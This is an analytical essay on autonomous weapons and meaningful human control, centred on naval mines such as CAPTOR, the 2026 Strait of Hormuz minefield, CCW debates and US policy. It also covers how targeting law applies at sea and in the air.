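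A mine drifting at two knots moves 3.7 km in an hour. If the current held, it would move almost 90 km in a day, and those who laid it would have little idea which ships it might meet. An anchored mine stays where people put it, which may be why the convention sets no fixed time for making it harmless. Article III requires only that the parties do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time". If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones, but only once military needs permit. After the war, each party must do its utmost to remove its own mines, and must tell the other side where it anchored any mines off that side's coast.

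Several loopholes weakened the convention. It bans laying mines off an enemy's coast only if the "sole object" is to intercept commercial shipping, so a navy can avoid the ban by claiming another purpose. It applies only if every party to the war has joined it. The study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that it has never strictly applied in any later war, and that its wording effectively excludes modern mines triggered by sound or pressure. The study also concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

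### Why CAPTOR drew so little objection

The CAPTOR mine selected its targets without human intervention and had no time limit on its operation, yet it caused little of the alarm that autonomous weapons cause now. UNIDIR wondered whether this was because the weapon could not move far.

It does help that the capsule stays in one place. If its torpedo can run 7 km, it threatens the same area of about 150 square kilometres after a month as on the first day, so a navy can avoid laying it near a shipping lane or neutral waters. But mobility can't be the main reason people object to a weapon, because most governments have banned anti-personnel landmines, which don't move, while homing torpedoes have drawn few complaints.

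CAPTOR was designed to attack submarines and ignore ships on the surface. Almost all submarines are military, and the few research and tourist craft sound quite different. CAPTOR was therefore more selective than landmines, which cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or old contact mines, which detonate against any ship. It would largely satisfy the ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

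Identifying a submarine's class does not establish which country it belongs to. Russia has sold Kilo-class submarines to India, Algeria and Vietnam, among others. An entry for that class in a weapon's target library could match a neutral country's submarine as well as an enemy's, and sinking a neutral submarine could start another war. Sound recordings of individual submarines would reduce the risk, but a navy may not have them. Restricting a weapon to purely military targets therefore protects civilians much better than it protects neutral sailors.

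A third explanation for the lack of objection is that these weapons put few civilians at risk. But a submarine may have 50 to 150 people on board. Those who survive the explosion may be trapped too deep to be rescued, and a submerged crew has almost no way to surrender. People may object less partly because the deaths of sailors trouble them less than the deaths of civilians. That is a reasonable view of what the law protects, but it does not show that anyone was in control of the weapon.

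The silence about CAPTOR may also be due simply to its lack of publicly known victims, which left campaigners without the kind of photographs and survivors' accounts they had used to persuade governments about landmines. The US Navy also appears to have retired it in the early 2000s, about a decade before diplomats began to argue about meaningful human control. The silence is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a similar weapon today, though CAPTOR's narrow choice of targets remains a good argument in its favour.

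### Sounds that go out of date

A weapon that recognises targets by their sound depends on recordings made before it was laid. Ships' signatures change over the years, and UNIDIR points out that updating the weapon's sound library is especially hard once it is out of contact. If an enemy submarine gets a new propeller, the weapon may let it pass, which is mainly a problem for the navy that laid the weapon. New vessels are more worrying for everyone else, because one may happen to sound like a target.

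Even if the library never went out of date, the weapon would make more mistakes the longer it waited. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, reports that about 138 vessels a day passed through the strait in 2025. Suppose a weapon on the seabed wrongly identifies one passing vessel in 10,000 as a target. Over nine days, about 1,240 vessels would pass, and the expected number of false attacks would be 0.12. Over a year, about 50,000 would pass, and the expected number would be five, assuming somebody replaced the weapon after each attack. A commander who accepts the risk for nine days has not accepted it for a year, so the approval should have a time limit.

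### Mines after an agreement

UNIDIR also warned that a war might end while an underwater weapon was still deployed. Something similar happened in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials said Iran began laying mines there in March, and that Iran's deputy foreign minister denied it. Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026) reported further minelaying in April, but Finley and colleagues wrote two days later that it was unclear whether Iran had deployed any mines.

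On 17 June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to resolve certain disputes arising from the war, according to Opinio Juris, but the agreement could not disable mines already laid. Nine days later, the UN's International Maritime Organization estimated that about 80 mines remained in the historic shipping lanes of the Strait of Hormuz, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026).

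Iran may not have been able to reach its mines either. In April, The Week's *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines* (2026) relayed an American account that Iran had not systematically recorded where it laid them and that some had drifted away. The account comes from Iran's enemy, but if it is right, even the people who laid the mines no longer knew what they were threatening. A legal analysis in Just Security calls losing track of mines a separate breach of the Hague Convention. No article specifically prohibits it, but a state that doesn't know where its mines are can't announce the danger zones accurately or remove the mines after the war. Under the convention, a mine that has broken loose should also be harmless.

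In late August, the American commander in the region said that divers, special forces and aircraft had cleared the established lanes over several months. On the same day, a maritime information centre warned that drifting or uncharted mines might remain in and near the lanes, Schuler reports. Some minefields from both world wars are still uncleared.

### Recall orders and permission that expires

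A recall order works only if the weapon receives it, whereas an expiry time needs only a clock inside the weapon. If the crew in the strait had set their weapon to switch off after three days, it would have been harmless for six days by the morning of the ceasefire. If a war ends at a random moment during the three days a weapon is permitted to operate, the weapon stays dangerous for another day and a half on average, and for three days at most.

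Navies have reasons to dislike short time limits, because replacing a minefield every three days is expensive and puts crews at risk. Instead, a weapon could stay active only while it keeps receiving a coded signal, but an enemy could then disarm the minefield by blocking the signal, without sweeping the mines. A weapon that stays active unless it receives an order to stop is safer for the navy but more dangerous for everyone else. A long time limit combined with a receiver for stop orders would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the commander can explain why the situation should remain much the same for that long.

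The permission could also expire for reasons other than time. A weapon might switch itself off after one attack, if its mooring breaks, or if it is mobile and can no longer estimate its position accurately enough. The last condition is especially useful under water, because a craft can't reliably stay within a geographical limit without a good estimate of its position.

But a weapon that has been switched off is still in the water, and sailors can't tell from the surface whether a mine is live. Finley and colleagues quote the naval scholar Emma Salisbury as saying that a country only needs to make people believe it has laid mines. Even if all the mines in Hormuz had expired on the day of the agreement, shipping companies and their insurers would have wanted proof.

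### How anyone could check

UNIDIR asked how outsiders could verify that a commander still had adequate control over a weapon that was out of contact, and how the commander would know that the weapon was working properly and nobody had tampered with it. It noted that underwater operations are much harder to observe than troop movements or satellite launches. After an attack, the evidence may be in pieces on the seabed. A torpedo destroys its own computer when it explodes. CAPTOR's capsule, however, would stay behind and could in principle keep a record of the sound that triggered the launch.

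Inspectors could learn more before the weapon enters the water. They could set the timers on some stockpiled weapons and check whether the weapons become harmless on schedule. They could also cut a mooring in a test tank, or play a recall signal through a loudspeaker. Navies would be far less willing to let foreigners examine their sound libraries, because these would reveal what the navies have recorded and which submarines they can recognise. Inspectors could therefore check a time limit more easily than a promise that the weapon attacks only the right targets.

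Before laying a weapon, a navy could also record who approved it, where it would go, which targets it could attack and when its permission to attack would end, and deposit a sealed copy with a neutral body. The copy could remain secret during the war and would show afterwards where to search and who had made the decision. It would not prove that the weapon stayed within these limits, but Iran's reported difficulty in finding its own mines suggests that even this modest requirement would be an improvement.

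## Whether a person must decide at the moment of attack

A navy that lays a weapon it can't reach must exercise all its control before laying it. With most other weapons, armed forces can choose when people decide, and governments disagree about how much choice the law leaves them. On 28 May 2025, Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the CCW expert group, asked an online meeting whether the law of armed conflict always requires "direct control or oversight during selection and engagement stages" or sometimes allows people to exercise control earlier, before the weapon selects a target by itself.

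Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, records that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise most of their control before the weapon selects a target. France wanted control during programming and again when commanders limit a mission's time, area and objectives. It added that the operator must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability and, in some situations, switch it off where feasible. Russia also accepted means other than direct control, but wanted each state to choose its own.

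The ICRC asked for control over a weapon's effects, not constant physical control of the weapon. Austria said that people need control during both development and engagement. It also objected to equating "indirect" control with "earlier" control, since people can also control a weapon indirectly during an attack. Human Rights Watch took the strictest position, that people should exercise control at the time of attack, "not long before".

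These answers lead to different verdicts on the weapon in the strait. Germany would probably accept it if the crew had set good limits, and Austria would probably reject it because nobody controls the engagement. The ICRC's verdict would depend largely on whether the limits contained the weapon's effects. Human Rights Watch might accept it for a short time after the crew left, if at all.

No treaty directly settles the chair's question. The United States told the meeting that neither treaties nor customary law require human control, and it joined Israel and Russia in opposing the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Australia and Britain supported the term but agreed that control is not a separate legal requirement. Britain still considered control essential for complying with existing rules. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over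 autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition still made an agreement on rules doubtful on 4 September 2026, the day the group adopted its report.

Austria replied to the Americans that the idea is close to existing law. It cited Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I and Rule 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which require attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Attackers are therefore expected to keep some control after the decision to attack. But these changes won't become apparent to an attacker who isn't watching, and neither rule specifies how long attackers must keep watching. An army that could have kept a camera on the target and chose not to should not be able to defend itself by saying it noticed no change.

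### The argument from proportionality

Human Rights Watch based its position on the proportionality rule. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. An attacker may not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
2. How much harm and advantage to expect depends on the situation around the target.
3. That situation can change quickly.
4. A judgement made long before the attack may therefore be wrong when the weapon strikes.
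5. So the person using the weapon must make the judgement at the time of the attack.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. If the danger is that a judgement will go out of date, the judgement must still be valid when the weapon strikes. Deciding at the last moment is one way to ensure that. An attacker could also have someone who can call off the attack keep watch, or use the weapon only where the situation is unlikely to change.

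"The time of the attack" is also ambiguous, because an attack could begin when the operator releases the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. With a rifle, the two moments are almost the same. The crew in the strait made their decision nine days ago, when they released the weapon, and nobody will make another when it selects a ship. They therefore decided at the time of the attack only under the first reading. Human Rights Watch presumably wouldn't accept that reading for the seabed weapon, so its position depends mostly on the phrase "not long before", for which it gives no specific length of time. The organisation also conceded that "absolute human control is not required" and said that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

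### A street, a ship and a closed channel

How long a judgement stays valid depends on how often something happens that would change it. Suppose that such changes occur at random, on average once every *T*. The chance that none has occurred after a delay of *t* is then e^(−*t*/*T*). The figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer varies:

| Situation | Average time between changes that matter | Delay since the last informed decision | Chance that the judgement still holds |
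|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded street | 10 seconds | 1 second | 90% |
| Crowded street | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 5% |
| Missile closing on a ship, crew has just checked for friendly aircraft | 1 hour | 33 seconds | 99% |
| Same ship, nobody has checked for an hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 37% |
| Mine in a closed military channel | 100 days | 9 days | 91% |
| Mine in a closed military channel | 100 days | 1 year | 3% |

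Human Rights Watch is right about attacks in a street. People step out of doorways and children run after balls, so an attacker who approved a strike half a minute ago knows very little about who is near the target now.

On the ship, a decision in the last few seconds adds almost nothing, because the officer needs to know about friendly aircraft before the missile appears. It is dangerous to count only the 33 seconds of the missile's approach as the delay, because the crew may have made its last informed decision much earlier. If they switched the guns to automatic an hour ago and nobody has checked the schedule since, that decision is an hour old.

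The channel leads to a navy's own base, and the navy has closed it to civilian ships. The closure keeps the situation stable, so a mine there can rely on a human judgement made days earlier. This depends on patrol boats turning away fishermen and on somebody telling the minelayers if a hospital ship gets permission to enter. If the patrols stop, the situation will change far more often than once in 100 days. A ceasefire would invalidate the judgement at once, even if the channel were empty.

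The formula favours the attacker too much because it treats changes as chance events, when fighting causes many of them. For example, families leave their houses when the first bombs fall, so an attack can invalidate the judgement that justified it.

Human Rights Watch also answers examples like the channel by pointing to cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Supporters often argued that these weapons would be safe against tanks in a desert, but states that had them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. Human Rights Watch concluded that the level of human control should determine which settings are suitable for a weapon, not the other way round. This history is a good reason to distrust promises about where armed forces will use a weapon, and to prefer limits that outsiders can check. It doesn't show that an attack on tanks in an empty desert was outside human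 control.

### Judgement without control, and control without judgement

The UN's term contains both "judgement" and "control", and several governments at the May meeting thought these were different things. Varella reports that South Africa used "control" for direct engagement with the weapon, which keeps it under human oversight throughout the targeting process, and "judgement" for higher-level decisions about when, how and under what conditions to use the weapon.

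Australia also associated judgement with commanders, including their decision to use a particular weapon in a particular operation. But its idea of control was much broader than South Africa's and covered every measure that determines a weapon's effects, from design and testing to mission settings. Britain described judgement as the ability to make a decision or form an objective opinion about what to do. It described control as the means of ensuring human intervention throughout a weapon's life and of controlling its effects in use.

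The dispute about direct control is therefore partly about words. If a commander confines a weapon to four square kilometres for one hour, Australia would call those limits control, while South Africa would call the commander's decision judgement and would still expect somebody to oversee the weapon. Both governments could sign a treaty requiring "judgement and control" and then give their crews different orders.

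The United States has gone further in separating control from judgement. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgement over the use of force, by reflexively approving each recommended strike. Horowitz and Scharre had objected to nearly the same behaviour in their example of a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, but they described the problem as a lack of control.

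The USS Gettysburg is a less artificial example. Its captain could choose whether to fire, but judged badly because the picture of the air around the ship was wrong. By contrast, crews who drop a CBU-105 on a column can judge the column carefully, but they can't choose which vehicle each warhead hits.

The American argument shows that control is of little use without judgement, but not that judgement is enough. A commander may correctly judge that an area of sea contains no civilian ships, but that judgement is useless if the weapon drifts out of the area. At the May meeting the United States acknowledged that controlling a weapon is one way of complying with the law, but objected to making control the general standard.

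### American policy in 2026

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to decide at the moment of attack. It relies heavily on earlier review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Supervised weapons that protect crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks can skip this review if they attack only objects, so an automatic gun that fired at people approaching a base would still need approval.

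The directive doesn't define which levels of human judgment are "appropriate", and outsiders can't easily infer them from practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive and to which weapons.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 wording seems to remain in force.

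It is less clear how much weight that wording still has. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo on AI from January "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that adversaries might trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has since approved its own rules.

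The June memorandum calls for all AI that the armed forces adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It does not mention human judgment. The requirement fits awkwardly with the American position in Geneva and, taken literally, is stricter than anything Germany or Australia asked for in May 2025. A submerged weapon that used AI to recognise engines would stop meeting it as soon as the weapon lost contact.

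### Moving the decision up the chain of command

American policy leaves the main human decision to commanders, and several theorists defend that choice. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that the debate about human control focused too much on the operator and neglected the targeting process. By the time a pilot takes off on a planned mission, analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders have made most of the decisions.

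Ekelhof's account fits planned air attacks well, but it describes how armed forces work and doesn't settle how much of the process must stay human. That question matters more now that software does some of the work before an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes AI-enabled systems that combine sensor feeds, select targets and determine when to strike them, and proposes treating this whole chain as a weapon system in its own right. Human control at an earlier stage achieves little if the people there approve a machine's suggestions by reflex.

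The law of armed conflict offers a possible standard. Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to be under a command responsible for its subordinates' conduct, and requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law. By this standard, a commander has enough control over a weapon if they can direct its use, foresee its effects and limit them well enough to answer for the result. Devitt (2023) similarly argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that legal responsibility requires a person to direct the system's activities and be accountable for its behaviour, and that command can provide this without constant direct control.

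Devitt adapts the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous weapon may do in situations where people can't decide well, either because events move too fast or because so little happens that nobody can stay alert.

The commander would have to prepare the directive by working with the weapon in trials, exercises and simulations. A simulation could slow down a missile attack so people could examine each of the machine's decisions, or compress a submarine's month-long patrol into an afternoon. After an incident, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed.

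Human Rights Watch argues from proportionality that the judgement should be made when the facts are fresh, whereas Devitt wants it made when people have time to think, since careful deliberation can't be speeded up. Both conditions are desirable, but at the moment of attack often only the first can be met. The soldier in the hallway, for example, has current facts but only a fraction of a second to consider them. In a sensible procedure, people would deliberate early about what the weapon may attack, with a check as late as possible that the facts still match.

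The medical comparison fails in two ways. First, a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's concerns other people, who have not consented to it. Second, when something unforeseen happens in hospital, a doctor can ask what the patient would have wanted, but a weapon has nobody to ask, so its directive ought to make it hold fire in any situation the directive doesn't cover. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such contracts, and does not set out specific legal limits.

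Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They start from mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. A machine would act within the commander's intent, which covers the purpose of the operation, the method and the desired end state. Devitt would list permitted actions in advance, whereas they would delegate authority to the machine and expect it to show some initiative. This is attractive because an enemy can jam a radio link, and a unit that has to wait for permission will lose to one that can act without it.

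Mission command depends on qualities that machines may lack. Hepworth and colleagues rate, in a table, how far its principles apply to machines, giving "yes" to accepting risk, "no" to mutual trust, and "yes and no" to understanding, intent, orders and initiative. These ratings are a weak basis for delegating decisions about killing. A lieutenant given a vague order can recognise that the situation has changed, refuse to do something unlawful and stand trial for getting it wrong, whereas a machine can at best stay within its settings, so Devitt's list of permitted actions is the safer of the two proposals.

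In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. If so, a reckless attack is under human control just as much as a careful one. In 2013, Article 36 made the same complaint about the British promise of "human control".

The monograph's practical advice is better than this premise. Deveraux observes that Directive 3000.09 explains in detail how to get permission to develop a weapon but gives commanders little guidance on using it, and would fill the gap with four requirements:

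- **Certification:** the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons receive special training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority:** a commander may launch the weapon after a trained and certified staff has completed the legal planning process, as with other destructive munitions.
- **Restrictions:** general rules limit the targets and situations, and a checklist makes the staff set further limits for each mission.
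- **Accountability:** commanders answer for unintended attacks, and a reporting system spreads the lessons, much as the armed forces already do for aircraft accidents.

A commander could fail any of these requirements, so they can distinguish good control from bad. But they mainly test whether the staff followed a procedure. A certified staff could complete the checklist on Monday for a weapon that strikes on Friday. The framework would be stronger if the authority to launch lapsed after a fixed time, or as soon as someone reported a relevant change.

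Deveraux also appeals to precedent, since American forces have long let machines hunt important targets, shoot down missiles and deny ground to an enemy without a person approving each shot. The last example refers to mines, an unfortunate precedent given the ban on anti-personnel ones.

### When everyone has a share

If control is divided among a chain of people, each of them may have too little. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control between developers, commanders and operators, and concludes that "No single actor bears all responsibility". Operators, who seem to be the last safeguard, may have the least control because they are tired, overloaded or too slow.

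Suppose a weapon sinks a ferry. The engineers had trained its software on recordings that included few ferries, and had mentioned this in a long technical report. A planner chose the area using last week's shipping data. The commander approved the plan because the staff had checked it, and the operator launched the weapon because the commander had approved the plan. Each did roughly what the job required and relied on somebody else for the rest, and nobody considered whether this weapon might mistake a ferry for a warship in this area.

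Prosecuting anyone in this case would be difficult, because war crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, and none of the four had any of these. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have warned them and failed to act. But a weapon is not a subordinate and can't commit a breach, so the commander could be responsible under this rule only if one of the commander's subordinates broke the law.

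All the blame may instead fall on the person nearest the trigger. Hawley objected when an army board blamed one officer for the Patriot shootdown of the F-18.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon, so a chain of responsibility is always present. This is true of the ferry, but it doesn't help much, because four people made decisions and none made the one that mattered. A better reply is that the state remains responsible for everything its armed forces do, whichever officer was at fault. That gives the victims' government somebody to hold to account, but it does little to ensure that anyone asks about ferries before the launch.

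Just Security accepts part of the objection and wants states to specify where, when and by whom judgement is exercised. At the May meeting, South Africa had similarly asked for a text that explicitly separates responsibility for authorising a weapon's use from responsibility for engaging a target. Such rules would help most if they also required one person to approve the whole attack. That person would need to know what the engineers and planners had assumed, and have the power to refuse. In the ferry case, the commander would have had to read a plain statement that the software had little information about ferries, shown next to a map of ferry routes.

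Naming a responsible person may not be enough when a weapon waits before it fires. Officers change posts every year or two, and a watch on a ship lasts a few hours. If the commander who approved the weapon in the strait leaves before it fires, someone else has to take over the responsibility and receive the information needed to exercise it. The new watch on Gettysburg never received the information it needed.

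## Whether the domain matters or the conditions inside it

It may seem obvious that weapons need less direct control on the open sea, in deep water or in the airspace around a warship, because few civilians travel there. A weapon that stays active after its commander has changed posts, for example, seems less alarming at sea than in a city.

Ireland came close to this view at the expert group's online meeting in May 2025. According to Varella, it suggested that weapons might need less direct control in places with very few civilians, "such as the open sea", than in towns. Weapons would need more human judgment where targets are hard to tell apart, for example when some soldiers are hors de combat. Ireland also wanted to consider how predictably a weapon behaves and how reliably it can comply with distinction and proportionality.

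CNA (2018) makes the best case for the simple view. It criticises diplomats for concentrating on the hardest problem, telling civilians from insurgents without uniforms in a city. Under water and in air defence, civilians are rare or easy to identify, and missiles, combat aircraft and armoured vehicles are easier to recognise as military. CNA suggests a "crawl-walk-run" approach, in which armed forces would first use autonomous weapons in the easier settings and learn from the results before considering harder ones. Approval for one setting would not carry over to another. For example, American forces dropped one of their largest bombs in 2017 on a part of Afghanistan where they expected no civilians, but that did not imply permission to drop it on a city.

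Experience seems to support CNA, but it can't show how much of the safety came from the domain. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that the sophisticated autonomous weapons then in service generally operated in the air or at sea, where the risk to civilians was very small. These weapons were also defensive, fired at other machines and had operators who could override them. Because all these safeguards were present at once, their effects can't be separated. CNA also concedes that air defences may shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot did.

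### Quiet and crowded places

We can test the simple view by comparing places within the same domain. Suppose that a weapon mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian ships, vehicles or aircraft it detects for a target, and that nobody can stop it. The traffic figure for the strait is the 2025 average for Hormuz, and the other figures are invented:

| Place | Civilian craft or vehicles detected in a day | People aboard each | Civilians hit in a day, on average |
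|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-ocean | 1 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Busy strait | 138 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Empty desert | 1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| City | 20,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Closed air-defence zone | 0.1 | 150 | 0.015 |
| Airline route | 200 | 150 | 30 |

The three quiet places (the desert, the closed zone and the mid-ocean) differ in danger by a factor of ten at most. Yet the strait is 138 times as dangerous as the mid-ocean, the airline route is 2,000 times as dangerous as the closed zone, and the city is 20,000 times as dangerous as the desert. A commander would learn much more about the danger from the amount of traffic than from the domain.

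The calculation leaves out bystanders near a correctly identified target, and a real weapon may recognise ships more reliably than cars. But even if the error rate were ten times higher in one domain than in another, every quiet place in the table would still be safer than every crowded one.

The same place can also change from quiet to crowded. Airspace that is closed in the morning may be an airline route by the evening, and sometimes an airline route crosses a battlefield, as it did when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

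Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue in *Out of the Loop* that a weapon with no ability to distinguish civilians from combatants may be lawful against tanks in a remote desert, or on the high seas far from shipping routes, but would not be lawful along a road with both military and civilian traffic. They add that people must be able to confine such a weapon to its area, and arguably to a limited time, since few places are always empty of civilians. The argument depends on the absence of civilians, so it applies equally on land and at sea.

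Risk can also vary within one domain for reasons unrelated to traffic. CNA describes a study of American air operations in Afghanistan which found that the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft. Many people had expected the opposite, because drones had excellent cameras and relatively small weapons. CNA attributes the difference to a complicated command structure and poor sharing of information, and cautions that the finding applies to that period and setting.

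### The "uncluttered" sea

In 2015, UNIDIR questioned the common description of the sea as "uncluttered" because the strategically important parts are crowded or contested. Its examples were the Red Sea, the waters around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas, and the Arctic, where melting ice is exposing routes, oil and gas. UNIDIR accepted that most of the sea is empty, but compared it to outer space, which is also mostly empty even though satellites crowd into a few useful orbits.

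A navy usually wants to control a shipping lane, a strait or a coast, and all of these attract civilian ships. Naval battles are therefore likely to happen in busier waters than the average stretch of ocean. *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* (Kraska, 2025) notes that most major naval battles have taken place near land. Long-range missiles such as China's DF-26, which can travel about 4,000 km, may move some future battles further out, but they can also reach many places where ships gather.

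UNIDIR expected the sea to become more crowded, partly because uncrewed craft make it cheaper to put objects there. It also pointed out that states have different rights on the high seas, in a country's territorial waters and in its exclusive economic zone. So "at sea" is too broad a category even for deciding where a weapon may go.

### The conditions that matter

Five conditions largely determine how much human control an attack needs:

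| Condition | Less control may be enough | More control is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians present | A channel that a navy has closed and patrols | A strait that ferries cross |
| Kind of target | A missile with nobody on board | A person, who may surrender |
| Reliability of identification | A warship's outline in open water | One engine among dozens in a harbour |
| Mobility | A capsule anchored to the seabed | A craft that searches as it travels |
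| Duration | A torpedo whose battery lasts minutes | A mine that stays live for months |

The conditions also affect one another. An anchored weapon such as CAPTOR threatens the same area however long it waits. A craft that can detect ships 5 km away and travels at 5 knots could search almost 67,000 square kilometres in 30 days, slightly more than the area of Latvia, if it never crossed its own track. The commander would have to know about the civilian traffic throughout that area.

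Two further conditions, the time available and contact with the weapon, determine how much control is possible once the weapon is active. The officer facing a fast missile has 13 seconds to intervene, and the crew of the seabed weapon can't intervene at all. Mistakes are no less harmful in these cases, so if people can't correct a decision later, they need better information when they make it and stricter limits on what the weapon may do.

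Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, sort military uses of AI differently, into 75 contexts that combine five domains, five types of operation and three phases of conflict. They designed the scheme for applying NATO's principles of responsible AI, which cover more than human control. Domain is one of three dimensions, so they too reject the idea that it settles everything. But an attack in the middle of the Pacific and one in the Strait of Hormuz could fall into the same category, "sea, offensive, high-intensity warfare", although they differ in nearly everything that matters for control. When Meerveld and Lindelauf themselves compare the sea with space, they point to noisy sensor data, the time available for decisions and the consequences of error. A commander would find those differences more useful than the names of the domains.

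### Which targeting rules reach the sea and the air

The domain still matters in law. Articles 48 to 67 of Additional Protocol I contain its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Under Article 49(3), they apply to warfare on land, at sea or in the air that may affect civilians or civilian objects "on land", and to all attacks from the sea or air against targets on land. They do not otherwise change the law of combat at sea and in the air. During the negotiations in the 1970s, governments with large navies insisted on the phrase "on land", while others wanted to delete it so that the articles would also protect civilians at sea.

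Whether the articles apply depends on the possible effect on people on land as well as on the domain. They apply to an attack on a submarine at its berth because the explosion might injure dock workers. If a torpedo hits the same submarine in mid-ocean, it can't hurt anyone on land, and the attacker's duties come from naval treaties and customary law. The articles also apply when fighters shoot at each other above a city, where wreckage may fall on houses, but generally not when they do so above the ocean.

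Customary law fills much of the gap. ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) explains that many of the Protocol's rules now bind states in every domain, including at sea. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) likewise holds that the principles of humanitarian law apply as soon as anyone uses armed force at sea.

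Lawyers disagree about how much the content of these rules changes at sea. McLaughlin (2025), in *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, describes naval targeting law as based mainly on platforms, meaning ships and aircraft, so an attacker judges the status of a ship and not of each sailor. Kraska concludes from this, controversially, that an attacker assessing proportionality must count civilians near a warship but not those on board. In 1973, Israeli forces fighting Syrian missile boats sank two merchant ships in the anchorage at Latakia. Kraska would count harm to those ships because they were close to the missile boats, but not harm to a civilian engineer working aboard one of the boats.

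Kraska also thinks navies may attack a wider range of objects than armies. The San Remo Manual uses the Protocol's definition, under which a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action. The United States extends its definition to objects that support the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which could include a tanker whose cargo pays for the war. Kraska considers the wider definition especially suitable at sea, where countries have long fought over trade.

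This weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are easier to use at sea. A sensor may recognise a tanker, but it can't establish who owns the oil or what the money from selling it will buy. If the law allows a navy to attack more merchant ships, a person has to find out more before attacking one.

### "Feasible" and "reasonable" precautions

The Protocol also uses different words for the precautions attackers must take. Article 57(2) requires them to do everything "feasible" to verify their targets and take all "feasible" precautions in choosing how to attack. Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" in military operations at sea or in the air.

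Kraska reads "reasonable" as a lower standard and argues that it is justified because an attack on a warship is less likely to harm civilians than an attack on land. The US Navy's legal handbook uses the same word, as does the Newport Manual, a 2023 restatement of naval law. Kraska helped to write the Newport Manual, so it is not independent support. The *Tallinn Manual*, which covers cyber operations, also described the standard at sea and in the air as different from the one on land.

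The San Remo Manual, by contrast, calls for "feasible" precautions at sea too, and Britain's military manual closely follows it. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol partly supports each side. It calls "reasonable" a "little less far-reaching" than "feasible", but describes the nuance as "tenuous" and concludes that the purpose was apparently to reaffirm existing protections. The ICRC now considers the difference to have little practical importance, and the second edition of the Tallinn Manual takes the same view.

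The United States has argued that feasible precautions are reasonable ones, consistent with the mission and the acceptable risk to its own forces. That would also remove the difference between "feasible" and "reasonable", but by bringing the standard on land closer to the one at sea, whereas the San Remo experts had moved the standard at sea closer to the one on land.

The choice of word probably matters less for human control than this dispute suggests. Kraska's examples of reasonable precautions at sea include warning a suspicious ship by radio, sending sailors to board it, and postponing or aborting an attack when small civilian craft or neutral ships unexpectedly enter the area. To abort an attack, someone must notice those ships and be able to send the weapon an order. Kraska adds that such precautions depend on the time and information available, so a crew with only 13 seconds could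 be excused for not taking them. Under either word, a navy would struggle to justify leaving out a receiver for recall orders if it could have cheaply fitted one to the weapon.

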